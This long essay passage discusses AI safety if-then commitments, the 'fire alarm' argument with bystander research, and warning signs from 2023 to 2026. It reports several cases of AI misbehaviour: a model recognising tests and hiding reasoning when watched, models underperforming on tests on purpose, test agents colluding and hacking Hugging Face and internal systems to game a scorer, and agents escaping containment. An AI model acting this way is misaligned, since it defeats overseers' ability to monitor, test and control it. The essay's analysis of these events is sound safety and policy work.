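In 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor takes fewer precautions. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Under these conditions, OpenAI could not simply match what others do. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met every condition except the public statement, which anyone can check.

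GPT-6 Astra was the framework's hardest test. On 1 September 2026, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said the model was its first to reach the Critical level for hacking. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because even the first framework applied its limits to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a very dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. The trigger also had some effect, since OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the line and had earlier paused its largest training run to improve security. But safety then depended on whether the safeguards worked, and the testers could not determine whether Astra was safe. One reason, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the career-advice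 organisation 80,000 Hours, is that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Astra also wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading that reasoning.

Rodriguez points out that the capability test, "can it find unknown flaws in software that billions of people use?", is a yes-or-no question, and that the answer for Astra was yes. The uncertainty was about the protections, and OpenAI decided to release Astra despite it.

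### Putting the triggers into law

Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. In 2024 he hoped that within about two years the practice would be mature enough for governments to base regulation on it. A little over two years later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) published an outline for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

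Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, whereas most existing rules apply at release. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company, much as supervisors do in banks. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. As InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains, the government could block the training or use of a model that had passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article with a useful summary, adds that the agency would not have to show that a model posed an imminent risk.

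The remaining proposal, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, has a much simpler trigger. The wait would apply if the model was shown to be significantly more capable, even if nobody had proved it dangerous. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The agency could lengthen it substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own 14-day wait.

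According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right about the initial waiting period. A company could in principle go through the cycle six times a year with a 60-day wait, and four times even with a 90-day wait. But he may be wrong about the outline as a whole, since an agency could block a model altogether if its thresholds were strict enough.

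Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a law like the one it describes. Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. An agency that must prove imminent harm has to wait for clear evidence, which agreed thresholds are meant to avoid. Bullock suggested settling the matter by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

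In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's first essay in September, arguing that the industry should not police itself, especially not under the guidance of the company that was winning the race. The November outline partly addresses this objection by putting a public agency in charge of the thresholds. This is also the best answer to the problem of companies rewriting their own promises, because a company cannot amend a statute on its own, although it can lobby the legislature to amend it.

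Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argues that slowing down a little is not enough for someone racing towards a cliff.

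The permanent ban would still require a threshold and a test to decide which systems surpass human abilities. The temporary pause mostly avoids this measurement problem, because officials would have to define advanced development but wouldn't have to show that any particular model was dangerous. However, the pause would impose its full burden immediately, even if the danger turned out to be distant, and people who think it is distant would get nothing in return.

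### What the tests miss

Karnofsky concedes that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, because a model that fails a test may succeed with a different prompt, better tools or a little more training. He proposes that testers make a serious effort to get the best performance out of the model, and that developers apply the protections when a tripwire looks near, before a model crosses it. Anthropic built the first of these into its 2023 policy by treating a model as having any capability that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

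These remedies work best if a model that fails a test really can't do the task. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after working out that a high score would prevent their release. If-then commitments were meant to settle what counts as evidence before anyone had a stake in denying it, but such a model has something very like a stake in the result. A safety margin doesn't help much when testers don't know how far the model's true ability exceeds its score.

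Evaluators inside the companies could help, because they could watch a model during training and ordinary work, where it may behave differently than in a test. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have been slow to give them the promised access, mainly to protect their intellectual property. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with California law and another for its own use.

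Rodriguez also objects that, even with perfect tests, a model already exists by the time it fails one, and someone could steal it or it might try to escape. This is an argument for wide safety margins and for assessing risks before training, as Amodei proposes, although such an assessment is a forecast and so less reliable than a test.

### Dangers without an agreed test

Triggers set in advance suit weapons advice and hacking because people broadly agree on what success at these tasks would look like. Deception is much harder to define. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a concerned person in 2020 might have chosen AI that shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour as a trigger. Models have since done this, and the essay argues that companies should therefore pause now. But its triggers were written after the event, when it was easy to choose ones that models had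 met. A trigger this vague is also easy to dispute. It could cover a chatbot that pretends to have read a book, so almost anyone could argue afterwards that it was never meant for the case at hand.

Precise triggers also cause problems. In version 3.0, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where it determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it uses a different baseline, so it does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The wide range still shows that the best available measurement can be too uncertain to settle whether a threshold has been crossed, which leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to interpret the number.

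Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments don't suit every danger, and thinks risks that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by noticing them and reacting. For dangers that are sudden but hard to test for, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be required to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, with an independent body deciding whether the argument is good enough. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must stop if it cannot make its case, whereas in Karnofsky's weapons example it carries on unless a test suggests danger.

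Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that any regulator could judge such arguments. Because scientists do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, Westover and Sheffield expect companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". That is likely if the regulator approves models when in doubt. But if it refused them when in doubt, and tests were as unreliable as Astra's, it would have to block most new frontier models, and the trigger would then amount to the pause that Amodei opposes.

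## Whether people act on warning signs: the evidence from fires

If-then commitments specify in advance what will count as a reason to act. People who would rather wait for clear evidence are counting on such a reason to appear on its own, and on others to recognise it. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky replies that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He gives five reasons about forecasting why experts may not see AGI coming, and uses the fire alarm to explain separately why people who do see the signs may still do nothing.

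### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky thinks the main purpose of a fire alarm is not to tell people that there is a fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a fire. People get up when they hear an alarm but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is much stronger evidence of a fire.

His explanation is that the alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it too (this is called common knowledge), so nobody who walks out will look foolish. When people only notice smoke, they don't have that assurance, so they try to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried. The result is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone acts calm because the others look calm, though many are privately worried.

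Yudkowsky believes that people in this position misunderstand their own reluctance. They think they are hesitating because they doubt there is a fire, but that doubt would make them hesitate even more at an alarm. He suggests a way to check for the same mistake with AI. Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. Then imagine that everyone on Earth gives it the same 50% and agrees on what people should do when the chance is that high. If acting suddenly feels much easier, your hesitation had little to do with the probability.

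Yudkowsky predicted that every sign of AGI, short of a working AGI, would be open to dispute. Some people once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that chess was easier than they had supposed. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive things machines do will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Sceptics can therefore explain away each new achievement, and they will often be right. He took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, more seriously because its methods looked more general. But he admitted that nobody could say whether a machine champion at Go meant AGI was ten years off, because that would require records of how AGI developed on a thousand other planets.

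This part of his prediction has held up well. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI agents now write them, but reviewers rejected the ones that Kapoor and his colleagues tested, so people can still argue about the papers' significance.

His prediction about embarrassment was less accurate. He thought it might not become respectable to say that AGI was ten years away until very soon before it arrived. The heads of AI companies now say so freely, so unless AGI is imminent, the embarrassment faded sooner than he expected. The disagreement has continued, which suggests that embarrassment was never the only thing holding people back.

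### The room full of smoke

Yudkowsky's evidence for pluralistic ignorance is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university, and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room first. After a few minutes, white smoke began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through one-way glass and stopped the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

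| Who was in the room | Participants | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 24 | 18 people (75%) |
| One participant with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 person (10%) |
| Three participants together | 24, in 8 groups | 1 person in each of 3 groups (38% of groups) |

Half the students who were alone reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it. Of the 24 who sat in groups of three, only one reported it within four minutes. Latané and Darley calculated that if being in a group had made no difference, more than 98% of the groups would have reported the smoke. A student alone had a 25% chance of not reporting it, so the chance that all three members of a group would fail to report it was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%.

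The often-quoted 10% figure comes from one report among ten students, so a second report would have doubled it. The gap between 18 of 24 and 1 of 10 is still much too large to be luck. But the groups of three matter more for Yudkowsky's argument. The actors had been told to look unconcerned, and it isn't obviously foolish to take some reassurance from two calm people. In the groups of three, the students looked calm without being told to.

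Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

These answers fit two accounts. The students may have been frightened and hidden it, even from themselves, as Yudkowsky supposes. Or seeing calm companions may have changed what they believed, which is closer to the explanation Latané and Darley preferred. With AI, a signal that frees people to speak will bring out their fear if they are hiding it, but it won't help much if their colleagues' calm has persuaded them that there is nothing to fear. In that case, they need better evidence.

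### What later research on bystanders adds

The same two psychologists had already found a third possibility. In Darley and Latané (1968), *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, students talking over an intercom heard one of the speakers apparently have an epileptic seizure. The researchers led some participants to think that they alone could hear it, and others that one or four more people were listening. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were.

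These students could not see how anyone else reacted, so other people's calm could not have reassured them, and they had less reason to fear looking silly. Darley and Latané concluded that people feel less responsible when others could act instead. An alarm that everyone hears would not solve this problem, because each person could still assume that someone else is dealing with the fire, so the solution is to make a particular person responsible for dealing with it.

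The seizure figures look less bleak from the victim's point of view. If five people had really been listening, and each had independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would have been about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. In the smoke room, where people could also see others doing nothing, groups reported the smoke only half as often as individuals did.

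The psychologist Daniel Stalder found a similar pattern when he re-examined a 1981 review of such experiments. When bystanders could not communicate freely, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person, and more likely still from a larger group. Group size made no difference to the victim's chance of getting help when bystanders could communicate freely. Each extra bystander could help, but apparently also gave the others another reason to hold back.

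The best-known story in this field, that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping her, is misleading. Darley and Latané began their research after newspapers reported it. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* argues that the evidence does not support the story, but describes their experiments as robust.

The largest review, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less in company, though the effect is moderate. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when the bystanders were real participants instead of passive actors, and when they knew each other. In an earlier experiment, *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006), people alone helped more often than people with company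 when a situation looked only mildly dangerous, but company made little difference when it looked very dangerous. The researchers had expected this because people recognise serious danger faster and more clearly, and because doing nothing would harm the victim more.

Evidence from real streets is even more encouraging. For *Would I be helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts*. Someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. The footage came from city centres full of bars, so some of those who intervened may have been drunk, and it can't show what caused them to act.

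This should not reassure us much about AI. Fischer and his colleagues think people are moved to act by clear danger, and the danger in a fist fight is obvious. Signs of dangerous AI are disputed, so they are probably more like the smoke in the smoke room, which might have been steam.

An incident in the street figures also counts as a success if at least one person steps in. One person can report smoke or break up a drunken fight, but halting frontier AI development requires nearly everyone to act.

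Being in a group can also make people more likely to act, which is more encouraging for AI. *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention* (Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer, 1983) found that larger groups of strangers helped less, but larger groups of people who felt close to one another helped more. Many AI researchers know each other well, which gives them some chance of raising an alarm together, as company employees did in their letter of July 2026. It may also make them slower to doubt what all their friends believe.

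### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, who ran several of the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, wrote the most thorough criticism of the analogy, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She says she strongly agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of fire alarms.

Grace points out that people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm rang as well, but the people sitting with actors still stayed, while the person who was alone still got up to investigate. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited in their seats, some increasingly nervous, and left quickly only when a warden in a vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert, Ed Galea, who says diners could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they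 had time to finish their meals.

This evidence is informal. The psychologist who appears in the film of the smoke experiment told Grace that the participants were genuine but that his team had never written up the results. She also quotes a month's worth of tweets from people sitting through alarms, some of which may have been drills. We can't tell from this how often people ignore a real alarm. But it is enough to cast doubt on Yudkowsky's explanation, because common knowledge is easily undermined. If you know that people sometimes sit through alarms, you can't be sure when one rings that the others in the room think it is fine to leave.

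Grace thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and warn those who are too far away to smell smoke. They also give a cautious person a justification for acting. She says her housemates would think it reasonable for her to look around if an alarm rang, but might think her silly if she only said she could smell smoke. Some alarms are so loud that even people who aren't afraid want to get away from the noise. In schools and dormitories, people leave mainly because somebody in authority requires it, and whoever wrote that rule did so long before any fire, when they could do it without looking afraid.

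Most of these work gradually and don't depend on everyone reaching the same conclusion at once. People worried about AI can cite impersonal evidence too. Grace's example is her survey, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Grace also doubts that people stay in the smoke-filled room mainly because they are ashamed to look afraid. People find it just as hard to wear a cape in public or to be the first to dance, though neither would make them look frightened. She suggests that someone who stands up in a group is implicitly asking the others to follow, and risks finding out that nobody will. If Yudkowsky is right that people are ashamed of their fear, they should find it harder to leave if they have to say, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." But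 if they dread asking others to follow, saying this should make it easier, because it tells the others they don't have to come. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier, though nobody seems to have run the experiment.

It is hard to defend coughing over a questionnaire for six minutes, even if the smoke turns out to be harmless, when the students only had to walk down a corridor and tell someone. But the groups may not have been wrong about the danger. Three people have more information between them than one, and people who are alone may be too jumpy. The groups in the smoke room were right that there was no fire, and experimenters can never expose people to a real one to see whether groups would do better.

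She disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about what happens when there is no alarm. In her experience, people still investigate. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and frowns, a third goes to look, and concern grows or fades. The first person to leave makes it easier for the second. She thinks societies do roughly the same, and she cannot name a single decisive moment that made people take climate change, the ozone hole or the risks of genetic engineering seriously. Concern can also become associated with a political side, whose members may then find it embarrassing *not* to be afraid.

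Two of her cases show how much this process can achieve. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some genetic engineering experiments that had not yet harmed anyone, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in 1975. The first warning that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer was also published in 1974, and the United States had banned most such sprays by 1978. In March 1985, countries signed a convention that committed them to cooperate but did not require any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on binding cuts in Montreal in 1987, although nobody had yet proved what caused the hole.

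People began research, national bans and diplomacy to protect the ozone layer without a fire alarm. But the binding treaty came thirteen years after the warning, and shortly after a shocking discovery. Ozone loss was slow enough to allow for that delay. Covid, which is also on Grace's list, spread much faster, and many governments reacted weeks too late. Gradual concern works if the danger develops more slowly than the public discussion about it.

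Grace accepts more of the original claim than her title suggests. She takes no position on whether AI will produce a fire alarm, and she thinks people are generally somewhat biased against showing concern. She admits that the usual back-and-forth is not obviously up to the challenge, and says in a footnote that she suspects people will agree to act on AI only when it is too late. But she rejects the argument that we should act now because there will never be an alarm. Someone who has considered the evidence and thinks the danger is small should correct for the pressure to look relaxed, but may still conclude that it is small.

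Unlike Yudkowsky, she also concludes that if people need a fire alarm for AI, they should build one, because fire alarms don't arise naturally. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has a stake in the result, and getting respected institutions to agree on what action each result would require. This is close to the if-then commitments that followed two years later. Her account of why alarms work also suggests that a threshold does little by itself. People obey a fire warden in a vest, and few of the present commitments give anyone outside the company a similar role.

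### Exits, drills and codes

A fire alarm is useless in a building without a way out. People build fire exits, install sprinklers and rehearse drills before anyone knows whether the building will ever burn, and nobody takes these precautions as a prediction that it will. This is the strongest argument from fire safety for building a mechanism to stop AI before deciding whether to use it.

The history of these safety features also supports the other side, because theatres and factories mostly became safer after many people had died in them.

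The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago was advertised as "absolutely fireproof". It caught fire during a matinee on 30 December 1903, five weeks after it opened. The star of the show stood on stage and begged the audience to stay calm. Curtains hid some of the exits, and many doors were locked or had latches that people did not know how to work. About 600 people died. Cities across the United States shut their theatres for inspection, and new rules required visible exits and doors that opened outwards. A hardware salesman who had planned to attend the matinee helped develop the panic bar, which opens a door when a crowd pushes against it.

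On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle clothing factory in New York killed 146 workers, most of them young immigrant women. One of the stairway doors was locked, the fire escape collapsed, and the fire brigade's ladders did not reach the floors where they worked. New York State set up a commission to investigate factories and passed dozens of new laws within three years. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes the standards that many American fire codes adopt, had been concerned mainly with property, but in 1913 it formed a committee on saving lives.

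People knew beforehand what was wrong with both buildings. A Chicago fire captain had looked around the Iroquois shortly before it opened and found no sprinklers, alarms or telephones. The theatre's fireman told him the owners would dismiss anyone who complained, and the captain's superior said nothing could be done because the theatre already had a fireman. Four months before the Triangle fire, a factory fire in nearby Newark had killed more than twenty workers, and New York's fire chief had warned that his city could have one as deadly at any time. Automatic sprinklers had by then been on sale for more than thirty years. The disasters mostly created the political will to require precautions that experts already knew how to take.

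In the same essay, Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure", which holds that a society careless enough to ignore an obvious danger will not suddenly become competent after the next shock. Chicago and New York had ignored plain warnings and then improved a great deal, so the law is too strong as he states it. But the improvements were patchy. In 1942, eight days after an inspector approved the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston, a fire there killed 492 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits or a jammed revolving door. In 1958, a fire at a Chicago school, Our Lady of the Angels, killed 92 children and three nuns. The city already had stricter rules for schools, but they applied only to new buildings. The head of the fire protection association said there were no new lessons to learn from the fire, only old ones that people had failed to heed.

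Sprinklers are the main exception to the rule that safety measures follow disasters. Insurers promoted them in factories from the late nineteenth century, and in 1896 a group made up largely of insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association to agree on how to install them. The insurers acted without a famous catastrophe because they were already paying for hundreds of ordinary fires. Preparation can come before disaster when someone pays for the damage and sees it often enough to calculate the risk. Nobody is yet in that position for the loss of control of an AI system.

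The history of fire codes suggests that an AI disaster, if one comes, will briefly make governments willing to do things they had refused to do before. Whether they do something sensible will depend partly on what has already been prepared. After the Triangle fire, New York could spend years investigating and drafting laws because the next factory fire would not threaten the whole state. Someone who thinks no government will build a stop mechanism before a catastrophe still has a reason to draft the rules and develop the technology now.

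### Where fires and AI differ

The United States alone has more than a million fires a year, so engineers can compare deaths in buildings with and without sprinklers. Researchers can also set fire to a furnished room to see how fast the smoke spreads. They tune detectors against thousands of real fires. Nobody can tune an alarm for loss of control of AI in this way, because it has not occurred in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

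People also agree about what to do in a fire. Children learn it at school and practise it every year, and the right response is the same however dangerous people think the fire is. People who decide that AI has become dangerous have no such drill. One person would want more testing and another a worldwide halt, so even a warning sign that everyone accepted would not lead everyone to the same response. Grace notes the same problem with attacks on an ally, after which some people want a serious talk and others want to bring out nuclear weapons.

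A cautious person can also get to safety by leaving a burning building, whatever the others do, but nobody can get out of a superintelligence's reach. Hardly anyone profits from letting a fire burn, whereas AI companies earn money from the systems that might be dangerous, and governments hope to gain power from them. Most of the students who were in the smoke room with other people stayed in their seats even though they had no such incentive.

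If nine out of ten fire alarms in a building are false, people lose only a few minutes each time, which is worthwhile if the tenth saves their lives. But they do start to ignore the alarm, as Grace's examples show. A false alarm that halted frontier AI development for a year would be far more disruptive, and governments that had lived through one would be slower to respond to the next. An alarm for AI therefore has to be much more accurate than a smoke detector, but engineers have much less data to calibrate it with.

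Finally, a society survives its fires and can learn from them. The Iroquois Theatre fire killed about 600 people, but Chicago still had a city council to write new rules and fire captains who remembered what had gone wrong. Learning from disaster works for AI only if society can also survive the first disasters and respond to them. Brooks and Ng expect that it can, while people who fear a sudden loss of control doubt it.

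## What governments and companies did after the warnings of 2023 to 2026

In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted that no warning sign would convince everyone. Several have appeared since then. People usually reacted within days, but the strongest reactions came from AI companies, and most of those lasted only weeks.

### The pause letter of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Eight days later, an open letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus.

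No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a rival AI company that July. The alarm did lead to some preparation, though ChatGPT's success probably contributed as much as the letter did. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, and both countries announced institutes to test models. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

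People who favour waiting can call the letter a false alarm, because companies have trained many models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. The letter's supporters can answer that they wanted the six months used to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. In July 2026 OpenAI was still deciding for itself which safeguards its tests needed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

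That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that most of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

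The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but they had already found another way to produce the right answers. They believed the scoring program would also check *how* they got the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scoring program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing. Some agents reasoned that the attack was unethical and refused to take part.

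People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the system and testing resumed, because those in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. A New York Times report, quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, says that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on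 time.

This resembles the smoke-filled room more closely than anything that later happened in politics. The engineers were experts looking at their own systems, and they could have stopped the test at any time. But each sign looked like an ordinary fault, and no one had seen all of them. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the signals. In fairness, engineers at a large company see many alerts, and outsiders hear only about the ones that turned out to matter.

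Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and said so publicly the next day. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Publicity, accident or warning shot

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Some outside experts thought this was advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that OpenAI has emphasised the danger of its models since 2019 because dangerous technology also sounds powerful and worth investing in. The newspaper adds that hardly anyone had cared about the attack until OpenAI announced its part in it. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) worried that such self-serving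 hype would push regulators toward the wrong remedies.

Both wrote in July, before the detailed reports of late August. Those reports are hard to explain as advertising, because they showed that OpenAI had missed its own alarms and that the agents had also broken into part of its internal network and read 956 stored secrets. Independent investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises confirmed the scale of the attack. Thickstun may still be right about why OpenAI chose such dramatic language in July.

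Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that describing models as having their own intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. OpenAI's findings partly support her. The company had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its commercial products, and later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up can make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during such tests.

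If Khlaaf is right, the remedy is enforceable engineering standards rather than a halt. But her explanation is not reassuring, because OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any other developer and still failed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for the failures that complicated, tightly connected systems eventually produce. On that view, better engineering would make such accidents rarer but not eliminate them.

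Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was the most alarmed. She had expected to find a few agents that had each escaped separately. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they might then corrupt the company's monitoring and its next models. She is not sure people will get another warning as clear, because the July agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people.

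Her forecast will be hard to check, since an operation that succeeded in hiding would look the same as no operation. It also goes well beyond what happened in July. The attack is strong evidence that current agents can work together to do serious harm that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence is near. The agents were very good at hacking, but they misjudged their own test and spent days on a problem that did not exist. Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that they had not set themselves any high-level goal. He still thought the attack should be a wake-up call. These views are consistent, because an AI system can be dangerous without being superintelligent.

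### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. By then, OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that it too had stopped some of its riskier training, as well as outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In the autumn, both companies held back work again.

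| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in its riskier environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
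| Anthropic, autumn | Initial training of its next model | Six weeks |

Neither company stopped developing AI. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests during the first pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI used the time to change its rules. In June the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue. Under the new rules, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause an activity if an alert suggests a serious breach and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is a small if-then commitment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

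In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

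The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

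The second pause was shorter than the first but seems to have covered more, so we can't conclude from its length that OpenAI was losing its resolve. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Scott Alexander doubts that one company can do much more by itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and he expects that in practice its researchers and computing power would move to competitors. He would rather have companies promise publicly to slow down if the others do, and lobby the government to organise a joint slowdown.

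Pausing alone will also set a company back further as AI takes over more of the research. 80,000 Hours says that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but that the same pause might put it several months behind a competitor whose AI could do all of its research. The pauses of 2026 may therefore have set these companies back less than any later pause of the same length would, yet they lasted only weeks.

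### Amodei's essay and the replies

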